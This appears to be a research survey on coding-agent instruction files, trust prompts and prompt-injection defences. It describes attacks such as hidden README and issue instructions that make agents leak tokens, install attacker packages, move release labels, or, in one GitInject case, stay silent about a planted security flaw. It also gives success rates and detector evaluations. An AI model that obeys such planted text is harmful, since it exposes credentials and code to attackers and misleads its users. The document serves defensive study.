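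### Where agents look, and which file wins

Codex reads instructions from AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads them from CLAUDE.md. GitHub Copilot uses .github/copilot-instructions.md, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a .cursor/rules folder or a single .cursorrules file. A project can give Codex and Claude Code the same text by importing AGENTS.md into its CLAUDE.md with one line.

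The table compares the loading rules in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Personal file | AGENTS.md in the user's Codex folder | CLAUDE.md in the user's .claude folder |
| Project files at the start | From the project's top folder down to the folder where the user starts Codex | From the folder where the user starts Claude Code and every folder above it |
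| Files in lower folders | Not loaded | Loaded when the agent reads a file there |
| Two files in one folder | AGENTS.override.md replaces AGENTS.md | CLAUDE.local.md follows CLAUDE.md |
| Order in the prompt | Personal file, then top folder, with the closest folder last | The same |
| Size limit | 32 KiB for all files together | 4 MiB per file |

When files in different folders contain conflicting instructions, both agents keep all of them. Suppose a developer's personal file has an instruction for Codex to run `npm test` after every JavaScript change, but the file in the payments folder has one to run `make test-payments` instead. Codex joins the files and sends both instructions to the model. OpenAI says the closer file overrides the other because it comes later in the prompt, but this still depends on the model recognizing the conflict and following the later instruction. Anthropic warns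 that Claude may pick one of two contradictory rules arbitrarily.

In that example, the repository's text overrides the user's own. Claude Code also gives project rules priority over personal ones. That makes sense for formatting, where a developer should adapt to the team, but less sense for instructions to be cautious. One of OpenAI's sample personal instructions tells Codex to ask before adding a new production dependency, and a repository the user has just downloaded could override it with a line telling Codex not to ask.

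Instructions in a project's file can also outlast those the user gives in conversation. When Claude Code summarises a long conversation, it may lose an instruction given only there, but it then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk.

### What reaches the model

Codex sends AGENTS.md in a user message, according to Bolin, and Claude Code does the same with CLAUDE.md. Machina's *memory context*, an undated third-party guide to Claude Code, quotes a preface that the agent places before the files: "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Anthropic, however, describes the files as context that Claude tries to follow and doesn't guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague instructions.

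The files are also a small part of what the model receives. In the latest Claude Code request that Paixão and colleagues captured, tool definitions made up 57,346 of 74,078 characters. One tool's description was 19,290 characters long, more than all the ordinary instruction text, and included a rule about when the model may use the tool. At about seven characters a word, a CLAUDE.md of median length would add roughly 3,400 characters, or 4% of the total.

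Designated files can put all of a project's instructions in a known place, but the model also gets instructions from the vendor, which can contradict the project's and change without its involvement. In 186 of the 493 Claude Code releases that Paixão and colleagues captured, Anthropic told the model not to add comments to code unless asked. More recent releases tell it to match the existing code's comment density. A team whose CLAUDE.md called for a comment on every function could have seen the agent's behaviour change after an update, even though nobody had edited the file.

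For rules that matter, OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend more than written instructions. OpenAI's *Customization* advises teams to back AGENTS.md with automatic checks, such as linters and type checkers. Anthropic notes that CLAUDE.md affects what Claude tries to do, while Claude Code enforces the permission rules.

### What a trust prompt covers

A designated file helps only if the user has some reason to trust the project it came with. Several agents therefore show a trust prompt, a dialog that asks whether to trust a folder before the agent loads the folder's settings and instructions. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes Gemini CLI's prompt, which appears the first time the user runs the agent in a folder. Google leaves the feature off by default.

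IBM's *Workspace trust* describes what the company's agent, Bob, does when a user refuses to trust a workspace. Bob doesn't load the project's settings or custom modes, and it doesn't connect to the project's MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. It also asks before it runs any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else.

If the user agrees, project code can run before they type a request. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex then started the local MCP servers listed in the project's configuration file. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change where the computer looks for programs, so an automatic call to Git ran a program in the repository instead. Codex did ask a second time about hooks, which are commands that run at set moments in a session. The user reviewed the hook's definition but not the contents of any script it called.

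Sergey (2026) reported in *TrustFall* that Claude Code's trust dialog no longer warned about a project's MCP servers, but Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for servers in the project's .mcp.json file. Claude Code also shows a dialog when a project's CLAUDE.md imports files from outside the working folder. The dialog lists those files, and if the user declines, the imports stay off and the dialog doesn't appear again.

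Anthropic's and IBM's tools both save the user's answer about whether to trust each folder, so a "yes" today presumably covers a line that a colleague adds to CLAUDE.md next month. An agent in an automated workflow may have nobody to ask. Anthropic's documentation mentions the trust dialog only for interactive sessions, and an earlier version said that non-interactive runs skip the check, with one exception.

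### How many projects have these files, and what is in them

In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 GitHub repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents. They drew 500 from the repositories with more stars than the median and 500 from those with fewer.

| Share of repositories with | More popular group | Less popular group |
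|---|---|---|
| Any instruction file | 66.2% | 50.2% |
| AGENTS.md | 50.0% | 31.6% |
| CLAUDE.md | 40.4% | 24.6% |
| Copilot instructions | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| .cursorrules | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Several formats, among those with any file | 42.2% | 21.6% |

The Cursor figures are too low, because Shanto and colleagues didn't count the .cursor/rules folder. Gao and colleagues found a similar overall share in June 2026, when 29 of the 50 repositories they audited had an instruction file. They had chosen many of those repositories for their exposure to AI. Both samples favour projects that already deal with agents, so the share across all of GitHub is probably much lower.

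Repositories often keep agent instructions in several places rather than "one known place." Shanto and colleagues collected 3,387 instruction files from about 580 repositories, an average of nearly six per repository. A few large projects with a file in every folder may account for much of that average, but their code owners still have to protect every file.

Multiple files can also disagree. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject in different files and found that the guidance diverged in 16.1% of them. In Dawarich, an app for tracking location history, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with a program called Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Some differences are deliberate, but in a case like this the instructions depend on which agent the developer uses.

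Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 332 files by hand. Of these, 75.9% covered testing procedures, 70.8% coding guidance, 68.1% a description of the architecture, and 63.0% build and run instructions. Only 14.8% covered security. Depending on the format, developers had changed between 59% and 67% of files in more than one commit. These files were better maintained than those in the company survey cited by Xu and Wu, most of which had never changed. However, most edits added text and deletions were small, so old rules can still remain in the files.

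### Orders that stay outside the file

Over a third of the files had no build or run instructions, and about a quarter had nothing on testing. Shanto and colleagues found no instruction file in a third of the more popular repositories. If 63.0% of the instruction files in their sample also cover building or running the project, only about 42% of those popular repositories would give an agent a build command in a designated file. In the rest, the agent would have to get it from the README, the Makefile or the scripts that run the project's automated checks.

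Even a complete instruction file depends on text elsewhere. "Run `make test`" is an instruction in AGENTS.md, but the commands it triggers are in the Makefile. Anyone who changes the Makefile changes what the instruction does, and a reviewer who checks only AGENTS.md won't see the change. The same is true of "run the setup script".

Other features let outside text into the designated file. A README that CLAUDE.md imports can itself import another file, and so on for up to four steps. Anthropic's /init command has Claude read the codebase and write a first CLAUDE.md containing the build commands and conventions it finds. This can turn a sentence that was only information in an old document into an instruction, unless the developer catches it when reading the draft.

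A designated filename doesn't prove who wrote the file. Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the agent reads files in that subfolder, so a dependency copied into the project could presumably introduce its own instructions. Users can exclude such files by path, but only if they know the files are there.

### What an agent would lose

How much is lost by following the rule depends on what "read as information" means. An agent could completely ignore instructions outside the designated file, or it could treat them as evidence about the project and decide for itself what to do.

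| Text outside the designated file | If the agent ignores it | If the agent treats it as information |
|---|---|---|
| Setup steps in a README | It may never get the tests to run | It learns what the tests need and can carry out those steps |
| "Auto-generated, do not edit" | It makes a fix that the next build overwrites | It learns that a program writes the file and looks for the source |
| A comment warning against reordering two calls | It may reorder them and cause a bug | It learns that the second call depends on the first |
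| A hidden line reserving part of a form for humans | It may fill in that part | It learns what the project wants, and the user probably wants the contribution accepted |
| An issue asking agents to copy the project to an outside server | It loses nothing | It learns that somebody wants a copy, but the user's task doesn't require one |

The first version would discard all the legitimate hidden texts in Nakibly and Babo's census, while an allowlist of owners, members and collaborators would discard 37%. Projects could recover many of these texts by moving the instructions into a designated file, or by listing there the markers that agents should respect. But a claim on a task or a setting for a single pull request changes too often to go in a shared file.

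The second version keeps nearly all of the useful text, and it sensibly has the agent ask whether the user's task calls for a given step. But an attacker with no authority to give orders can still mislead the agent about the facts. For example, the attacker can write "the tests fail unless you run this script first", which contains no instruction. An agent that believes this and is trying to get the tests to pass will run the script.

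It isn't clear how much the designated files help. Paixão and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite differences between agents as one proposed explanation. Xu and Wu's experiment shows that agents follow the files even when the files are wrong, so a file could plausibly help or do harm depending on its quality. A capable agent might also work out most of the content from the code. Anthropic seems to agree, since its checkup tool proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews from CLAUDE.md, and keeping pitfalls and the reasons behind decisions.

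Testing how useful designated instruction files are wouldn't show whether an agent can do without instructions found elsewhere. To find that out, researchers would have to give two agents the same instruction file and tasks, and let only one act on what it reads in READMEs, comments and scripts.

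## The view that agents should be limited whatever they read

Even if an agent takes orders only from designated files, a stranger's false claim can lead it to run a harmful script. People who favour limiting the agent assume this will sometimes happen, however well the agent tells legitimate instructions from injected ones, so they concentrate on limiting what the script can do. The script can't do much harm on a machine with no passwords and no route to the attacker's server.

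The case for this view starts with the odds. A defender has to stop every attempt, while an attacker can keep rewording the text and needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition still helps. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with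 a hundred, so some targets probably resisted every attempt.

How much an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on the agent's access. If the agent's token lets it change a popular library, everyone who installs that library is at risk.

### Attackers who study the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those rates came mostly from tests using fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence.

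| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted text apart | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool output | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
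| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

(RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safety rules. The tests also differed between defences, so the rates don't rank them.)

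Depending on the defence, the attackers could see the model's internal workings, its output scores or only its final answers. They had plenty of computing power, and when attacking a detector they also saw its score after each attempt. In most attacks, software repeatedly proposed a text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write the next one. More than 500 people also entered an online attack competition. On a selected set of scenarios, together they succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

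One successful attack presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Legitimate setup instructions have the same form, which helps explain why the detectors struggled. Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors couldn't flag many of the successful texts without raising many more false alarms, though they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

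Real attackers rarely get so many attempts with such good feedback. But someone targeting a public project can often read its workflow files, set up a private copy with the same model, and test attacks there before posting anything.

### What has changed since

Models have become much harder to fool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

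Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams that share notes and their best attempts. It had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the target resisted the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios, but all 320 in only 66. Three leading open-weight models each resisted in one scenario. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted 150 tries in nearly every scenario, so a model that scores well against one attacker may do worse against a stronger one.

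In these scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model do something harmless and unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. A model might be more suspicious of a request to send out passwords. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google puts around its models, so the figures probably overstate the risk in a finished product.

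Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned, in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, the attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts to the newer ones.

None of the 12 defences in the 2025 study worked by limiting what the agent could do. Researchers have mostly used fixed attacks to test systems that do limit the agent, the same kind of test that made the earlier defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of one such system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one handwritten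 attack template, so a stronger attacker might do better.

### Taking away what an attack needs

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in a single session:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

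An agent that sorts strangers' bug reports has to read untrusted text, but its maintainers could withhold every secret from it and let it return only the name of a label. A separate program, which holds the access token, would check the name against a fixed list and apply the label. An attacker could then get the wrong label applied to an issue but couldn't get the token.

The separate program has to be strict, because removing the agent's own tools achieves little if that program runs whatever it receives. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, describes workflows in which an agent's output influences a later script.

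A coding agent on a developer's machine usually needs to read and change private code. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can do both, and the company restricts untrusted input by filtering it based on who wrote it.

Sandboxing instead restricts what commands can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in Claude Code where shell commands, and any programs they start, can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved sites. Both the file and network limits are necessary, because a command with open network access could send away any secret it can read, and one with free access to files could disable the network limit.

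In the web version, Anthropic keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox. A proxy checks the repository and branch before it attaches the real credential to a push. The backup instructions on those 531 websites would fail even if the agent trusted them, because the proxy wouldn't send the project's history to an unknown server.

Anthropic warns that an agent with any outside connection can still leak what it can read, and that one with write access to a project can still damage the code. If only the shell is sandboxed, the sandbox does not restrict Claude Code's own file tools, external tool servers or hooks.

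### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the model that decides what to do from the one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks for a label on every open issue about Windows. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the design, the system would work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program to fetch the issues, check whether each is about Windows, and label those that are.
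2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads each issue and answers the program's question.
4. The interpreter records each answer's source and permitted readers and, like FIDES, checks them against a policy before every tool call.

An issue written by an attacker can produce a wrong answer and so a wrong label, but it can't add a step, because the planner never reads it. The policy check is meant to catch attacks on the data within a legitimate step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who changes a recipient's address or a file name.

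According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark and used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which completed 84%. Like FIDES, it has difficulty with debugging, where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Developers would have to let the planner read the project's files, or ask the user about each command that came from a README.

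### One instruction, different permissions

Three demonstrations on GitHub show that the harm an injected instruction can do depends heavily on what the agent can access. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes an attack on the agent that sorted issues for Google's gemini-cli. The agent could edit issues, and its environment held a GitHub token and keys for Google's services. In a private copy with test credentials, an instruction hidden in a bug report got the agent to publish secrets in the issue. Without access to the secrets, the agent would only have made a strange edit. Google fixed the flaw within four days of being told about it.

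Daelman also found that, by default, the standard Claude Code and Codex workflows do not run for people without write access. Maintainers can turn that protection off with one setting, though Codex becomes vulnerable only if a second unsafe setting is also used.

In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two colleagues demonstrated an attack called "Comment and Control" on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* explains that text in titles, issues and comments got the agents to reveal credentials through GitHub. A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub might not stop this. The companies confirmed the findings, but Guan considered the fixes narrow. Google added warnings to the prompt, and Anthropic blocked one command instead of granting only the tools a security review needs.

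In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in real, temporary GitHub repositories. One pull request asked the reviewing agent to reveal a token that GitHub's checkout step can leave on disk. This worked in the Codex workflow they tested but not in the Gemini workflow, which didn't store the token there. Another instruction told an agent to move a release label to unreviewed code. The agent did so in all five runs started from the owner's account, but when an outsider sent the same text from a fork, GitHub's rules kept the workflow from starting.

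They then tested several changes to the workflows against nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks.

| Change | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
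| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown changes together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first change costs nothing, so there is little reason not to make it. The author filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because every attack in the set came from an outsider and the filter refuses to review outsiders' work. One attack that still worked against the combined changes only increased the owner's bill for using the model, at about $1.11 per pull request.

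### When the task needs the network

Setting up a project often means downloading packages and running their installers, and fixing code may require access to a test server. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

It helps to split the work so that an agent installs packages with network access but no secrets, then loses the connection before it accesses anything private. Meta allows this kind of one-way switch within a session. This split wouldn't suit a test that needs a password and a remote server at the same time, and a malicious package installed in the first stage could still alter the code in the second.

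### When people stop reading

Asking the user before each risky step may offer little protection, because Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own automated alternative.

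That alternative, a classifier that checks actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool output, so text planted in a file can't reach it directly. But it still relies on a model's judgement, and an adaptive attacker could look for actions it wrongly allows.

Approval may work better when it is rare and covers a larger decision. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, which should leave people more attention for those that remain.

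### Bad work within the permissions

An agent that is allowed to edit code can still write bad code. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project to its classifier, because developers can review them later through version control. Limits can keep a harmful change from going live immediately, but someone still has to notice it.

In one of the GitInject attacks, a contributor submitted code with a subtle security flaw and an instruction file that told the AI reviewer not to comment on that kind of problem. Claude didn't report the flaw, although it had done so when the file was absent. The attack needed no secrets, network access or commands. Neither removing the reviewer's power to merge nor restricting its tools restored the warning. The two changes that did stop the attack, removing Markdown files and filtering by author, both control what the agent reads.

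## Can wording separate the two, and what do false alarms cost?

Keeping harmful text away from an agent requires a person or program to tell it from harmless text. Supporters of detection expect better classifiers to do this. Many early detectors were trained on short chat prompts, and some newer ones trained on the kind of text agents read make far fewer mistakes. Critics think training will stop helping at some point, because the text often lacks the information needed to tell whether it is harmful. For example, "Run this script before the tests" doesn't show who wrote the instruction or what the script does.

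The disagreement is partly about how many attacks look like that sentence. Some attackers in the GitHub census ordered an agent to print its secret token, and a good classifier should learn to catch such orders. But a detector is only useful if people can tolerate its mistakes, so false alarms matter as much as missed attacks.

### What sets off the alarm

When Nakibly and Babo searched for attack phrases, 116 of their 123 matches were false alarms. Ordinary English such as "return exactly" and "new instructions" caused 53 of these. Another 29 came from security reports and discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 came from tests of filters and injection detectors. The other 22 were mostly anti-AI notices, checklists and games.

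Language models also raised many false alarms. Of the posts that remained after the comparison with project templates, the stronger of the two models in the census had labeled 1,019 as attacks, and manual review confirmed 32. Of the rest, 830 were false positives, and 101 were messages from projects to their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembles an attack. The other 56 were content override or defensive text. The model had also mislabeled 11 real attacks as content override.

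Similarly, a model flagged hidden text in the READMEs of 1,864 repositories, but 94% of them contained nothing aimed at agents. Almost a thousand had only tags from documentation generators or "auto-generated, do not edit" notices. Nakibly and Babo had told the model to flag anything that could steer an agent, so they expected many false alarms.

### Fifteen detectors on harmless text

Liu measured false alarms using AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks, which comes with the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls with no attack and no language model, which produced 339 tool outputs from 97 tasks. The outputs were certain to be harmless, so any alarm on them was false. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged even one of its outputs.

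PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. The message contains no instruction at all.

The table shows five of the 15 detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal threshold. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming questions.

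| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
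| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard scored best of all 15 on BIPIA, which isn't surprising because it had trained on complete BIPIA examples, but it was nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Liu also tested whether training on an attack's exact words helps. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the injections that used those instructions and 55.8% of the rest. It seems to have learned to recognize whole documents that resemble its training examples, much more than the attacks themselves.

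Formatting caused most of PIGuard's false alarms on READMEs. It flagged 24.6% of harmless README passages of 80 to 220 words, and the flagged ones were full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup, the rate fell to 5.6%. Engineers can fix that kind of error easily, which supports the case for detection. But even at 5.6%, a README with ten such passages would have a 44% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

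The Horizon-Labs detector is the best evidence that detection is improving. It scored highest on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, even though Liu's audit found no overlap between the detector's training data and the three benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them. On a mixed sample of READMEs, emails and web pages, it flagged 1.1% of harmless passages.

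These results probably overstate how well it would work on repositories. AgentDojo's harmless outputs are data such as calendar entries and bank records, which rarely contain instructions, so an injected one stands out. Liu also set the 1% threshold using the same harmless texts as in the test, and the attacks were fixed and had not been adapted to the detector.

Giving detectors the user's request helped less than one might expect. Two general-purpose models that received it caught 57.4% and 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections at the 1% threshold, well below Horizon-Labs. Both were small models from 2024, and Liu tried only one wording of the question. Sheltron, a small classifier that can also take the request as input, did worse with it, and its false alarms on AgentDojo rose from 10.6% to 26.0%.

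### When the harmless text is an instruction too

Instruction files are a harder test because the legitimate ones consist of orders to the agent. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected 100 such files from public repositories for *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026). They made a malicious copy of each by adding, at the top, an instruction to use an attacker's package instead of a well-known one. Five detectors then labelled all 200 files.

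| Detector | Malicious files missed | Honest files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 100% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

PromptArmor asks a language model, here GPT-5, whether a text contains a prompt injection. It missed the fewest attacks but flagged a third of the legitimate files. Wang and colleagues explain that the model mistakes many instruction files for injections because these files inherently consist of prompts for an agent. An order addressed to an AI is suspicious in an email, but AGENTS.md is meant to contain such orders.

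It might help to tell the judge that the file is supposed to contain instructions and ask it to look only for harmful ones. But that wouldn't settle whether the planted line is harmful, because it only asks for one package instead of another. Teams write such rules for good reasons, such as when they maintain their own version of a library. Someone would have to look up who publishes the package to tell a planted rule from a legitimate one.

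Skills have the same difficulty, and the scanners on public registries raise many alarms. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected about 84,500 audit reports by NVIDIA's SkillSpector from the registry ClawHub. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills. Even if about 20% of the registry's skills were malicious, which is the highest estimate, and SkillSpector caught every one, more than half of those recommendations would be wrong.

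They then tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best overall, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones when it ran on the open model Qwen3.6. On GPT-5.4, it missed slightly fewer (5.4%) but flagged 30.8% of the benign skills. ClawHub's rule-based scanner never flagged a benign skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

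Yang, Ying and colleagues traced 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. The most common cause, at 36%, was access to credentials or local files. For example, a skill that makes phone calls was blocked for sending its key to the company that issued it, which is how logging in works. Another 10% came from text that sounded like an injection. Nearly half of those instructions served the skill's own task. One of them, "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3", only moved a process to its next stage. One of the README attacks in the census made a very similar request, telling agents to run a long training procedure without confirmation.

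Rewriting skill-vetter's prompt removed many of these errors. On a fresh sample with GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from 66 to 9 among 150 benign skills, and misses fell from 11 to 6 among 150 malicious ones. On a benchmark not used in the analysis, however, the revised version still missed 32 of 154 malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 114 with Qwen3.6.

Yang and colleagues reduced SkillGate's false-positive rate to 1.13%, or about 17 of 1,500 benign files. Its patterns alone flagged 27.1% of benign files, but a language model reviewed the matches and dismissed most of them. The review also lowered the share of malicious files caught from 90.0% to 76.9%. Encoded data in documentation caused most of the remaining false alarms.

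The verdicts also change from run to run. SkillGate produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms in three runs on the same files, though a change by the model's provider may explain part of the difference. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard was much less stable in tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues. Across three runs, it changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills in one set collected from public registries. A publisher whose malicious skill fails such a check could submit it again.

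### What people notice

If the text contains enough evidence to tell injected instructions from legitimate ones, careful human readers should be able to find it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Told Me to Do It* using ReadSecBench, a set of 500 real READMEs with inserted instructions to send out a private file. They gave each of 15 people at a European university three of the altered READMEs and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal.

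None of the 15 readers identified an inserted instruction as suspicious. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews they reported nothing abnormal, and in 40% they complained only about grammar or odd phrasing. In the rest, they vaguely sensed something inappropriate but didn't pick out the instruction. Kao and colleagues deliberately didn't mention security, so the study measures what people notice during ordinary reading, not what they would find in a security audit. With so few readers, the true share who would notice could plausibly be as high as 18%.

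Kao and colleagues used the same READMEs to get an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, to send out the file in up to 85% of trials. Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional, so an attacker has reason to write in the plain imperative style of ordinary setup steps. Kao and colleagues also tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models as detectors, and found neither kind reliable without too many false positives.

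People who look for problems find more, but they disagree about what they find. Mecca and colleagues tested their scanner, SkillSecurer, on 345 skills with planted injections, and it detected all of them. It also flagged 45 of 130 probably benign skills, for 87 separate reasons. Three experts reviewed each reason, and a majority upheld 74, but the experts were split on 35 of the 87 (40%).

The experts upheld those 74 findings as accidental weaknesses and judged none of them suspiciously malicious. SkillSecurer was right about 85% of the time as a tool for finding bugs before publication, but if it is used to find attacks, its alarms on all 45 skills were false. An agent that refused to load any skill with a possible weakness would lose a third of the skills.

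Intent can stay unclear even after a careful reading. Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious and confirmed 95. They reclassified 34 as benign and left the other 28 out of their test because those were either risky but not malicious or unclear in intent. Excluding them was a reasonable way to get clean labels, but the published error rates therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

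### What one alarm is worth

How much an alarm says about a text depends on the detector and on how common attacks are. Write $b$ for the base rate, $t$ for the true-positive rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Out of all the texts examined, a share $tb$ are attacks that set off the alarm, and a share $f(1-b)$ are harmless texts that do. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, follows from Bayes' rule:

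$$\text{precision}=\frac{tb}{tb+f(1-b)}$$

The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of attacks for each harmless text:

$$\text{odds after an alarm}=\frac{t}{f}\times\text{odds before it}$$

If a detector catches 82% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is an attack by 82. That is strong evidence, but when the starting odds are one in several million, a flagged text is still almost certainly harmless.

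| Texts examined | Attacks among them | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real | False-positive rate at which half would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts in the GitHub census | 43 in 142.7 million | 35 | 1.4 million | One in 40,000 | One in 4 million |
| Posts with hidden text | 43 in 4.9 million | 35 | 49,000 | One in 1,400 | One in 139,000 |
| An imagined project that attackers target | 5 in 10,000 | 4 | 100 | One in 25 (4%) | One in 2,400 |

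These figures are illustrative, since they combine rates from different data. The 82% comes from Liu's simulated office and banking tasks, the 1% is a threshold that Liu chose, and the 43 includes only the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found. The third row is an assumption, though it is close to the estimate of one attack per 1,800 issues and pull requests for Google's gemini-cli. The conclusion for GitHub as a whole doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because even if there were a hundred times as many attacks, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

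At one minute per alarm, one person would need about twelve working years to check the 1.4 million alarms in the first row, but less than two hours to check the targeted project's 104. A detector with low precision can therefore still be useful. The project's maintainers might be willing to read 25 flagged issues to find one attempt to steal their credentials, especially if the alarms arrive over several months.

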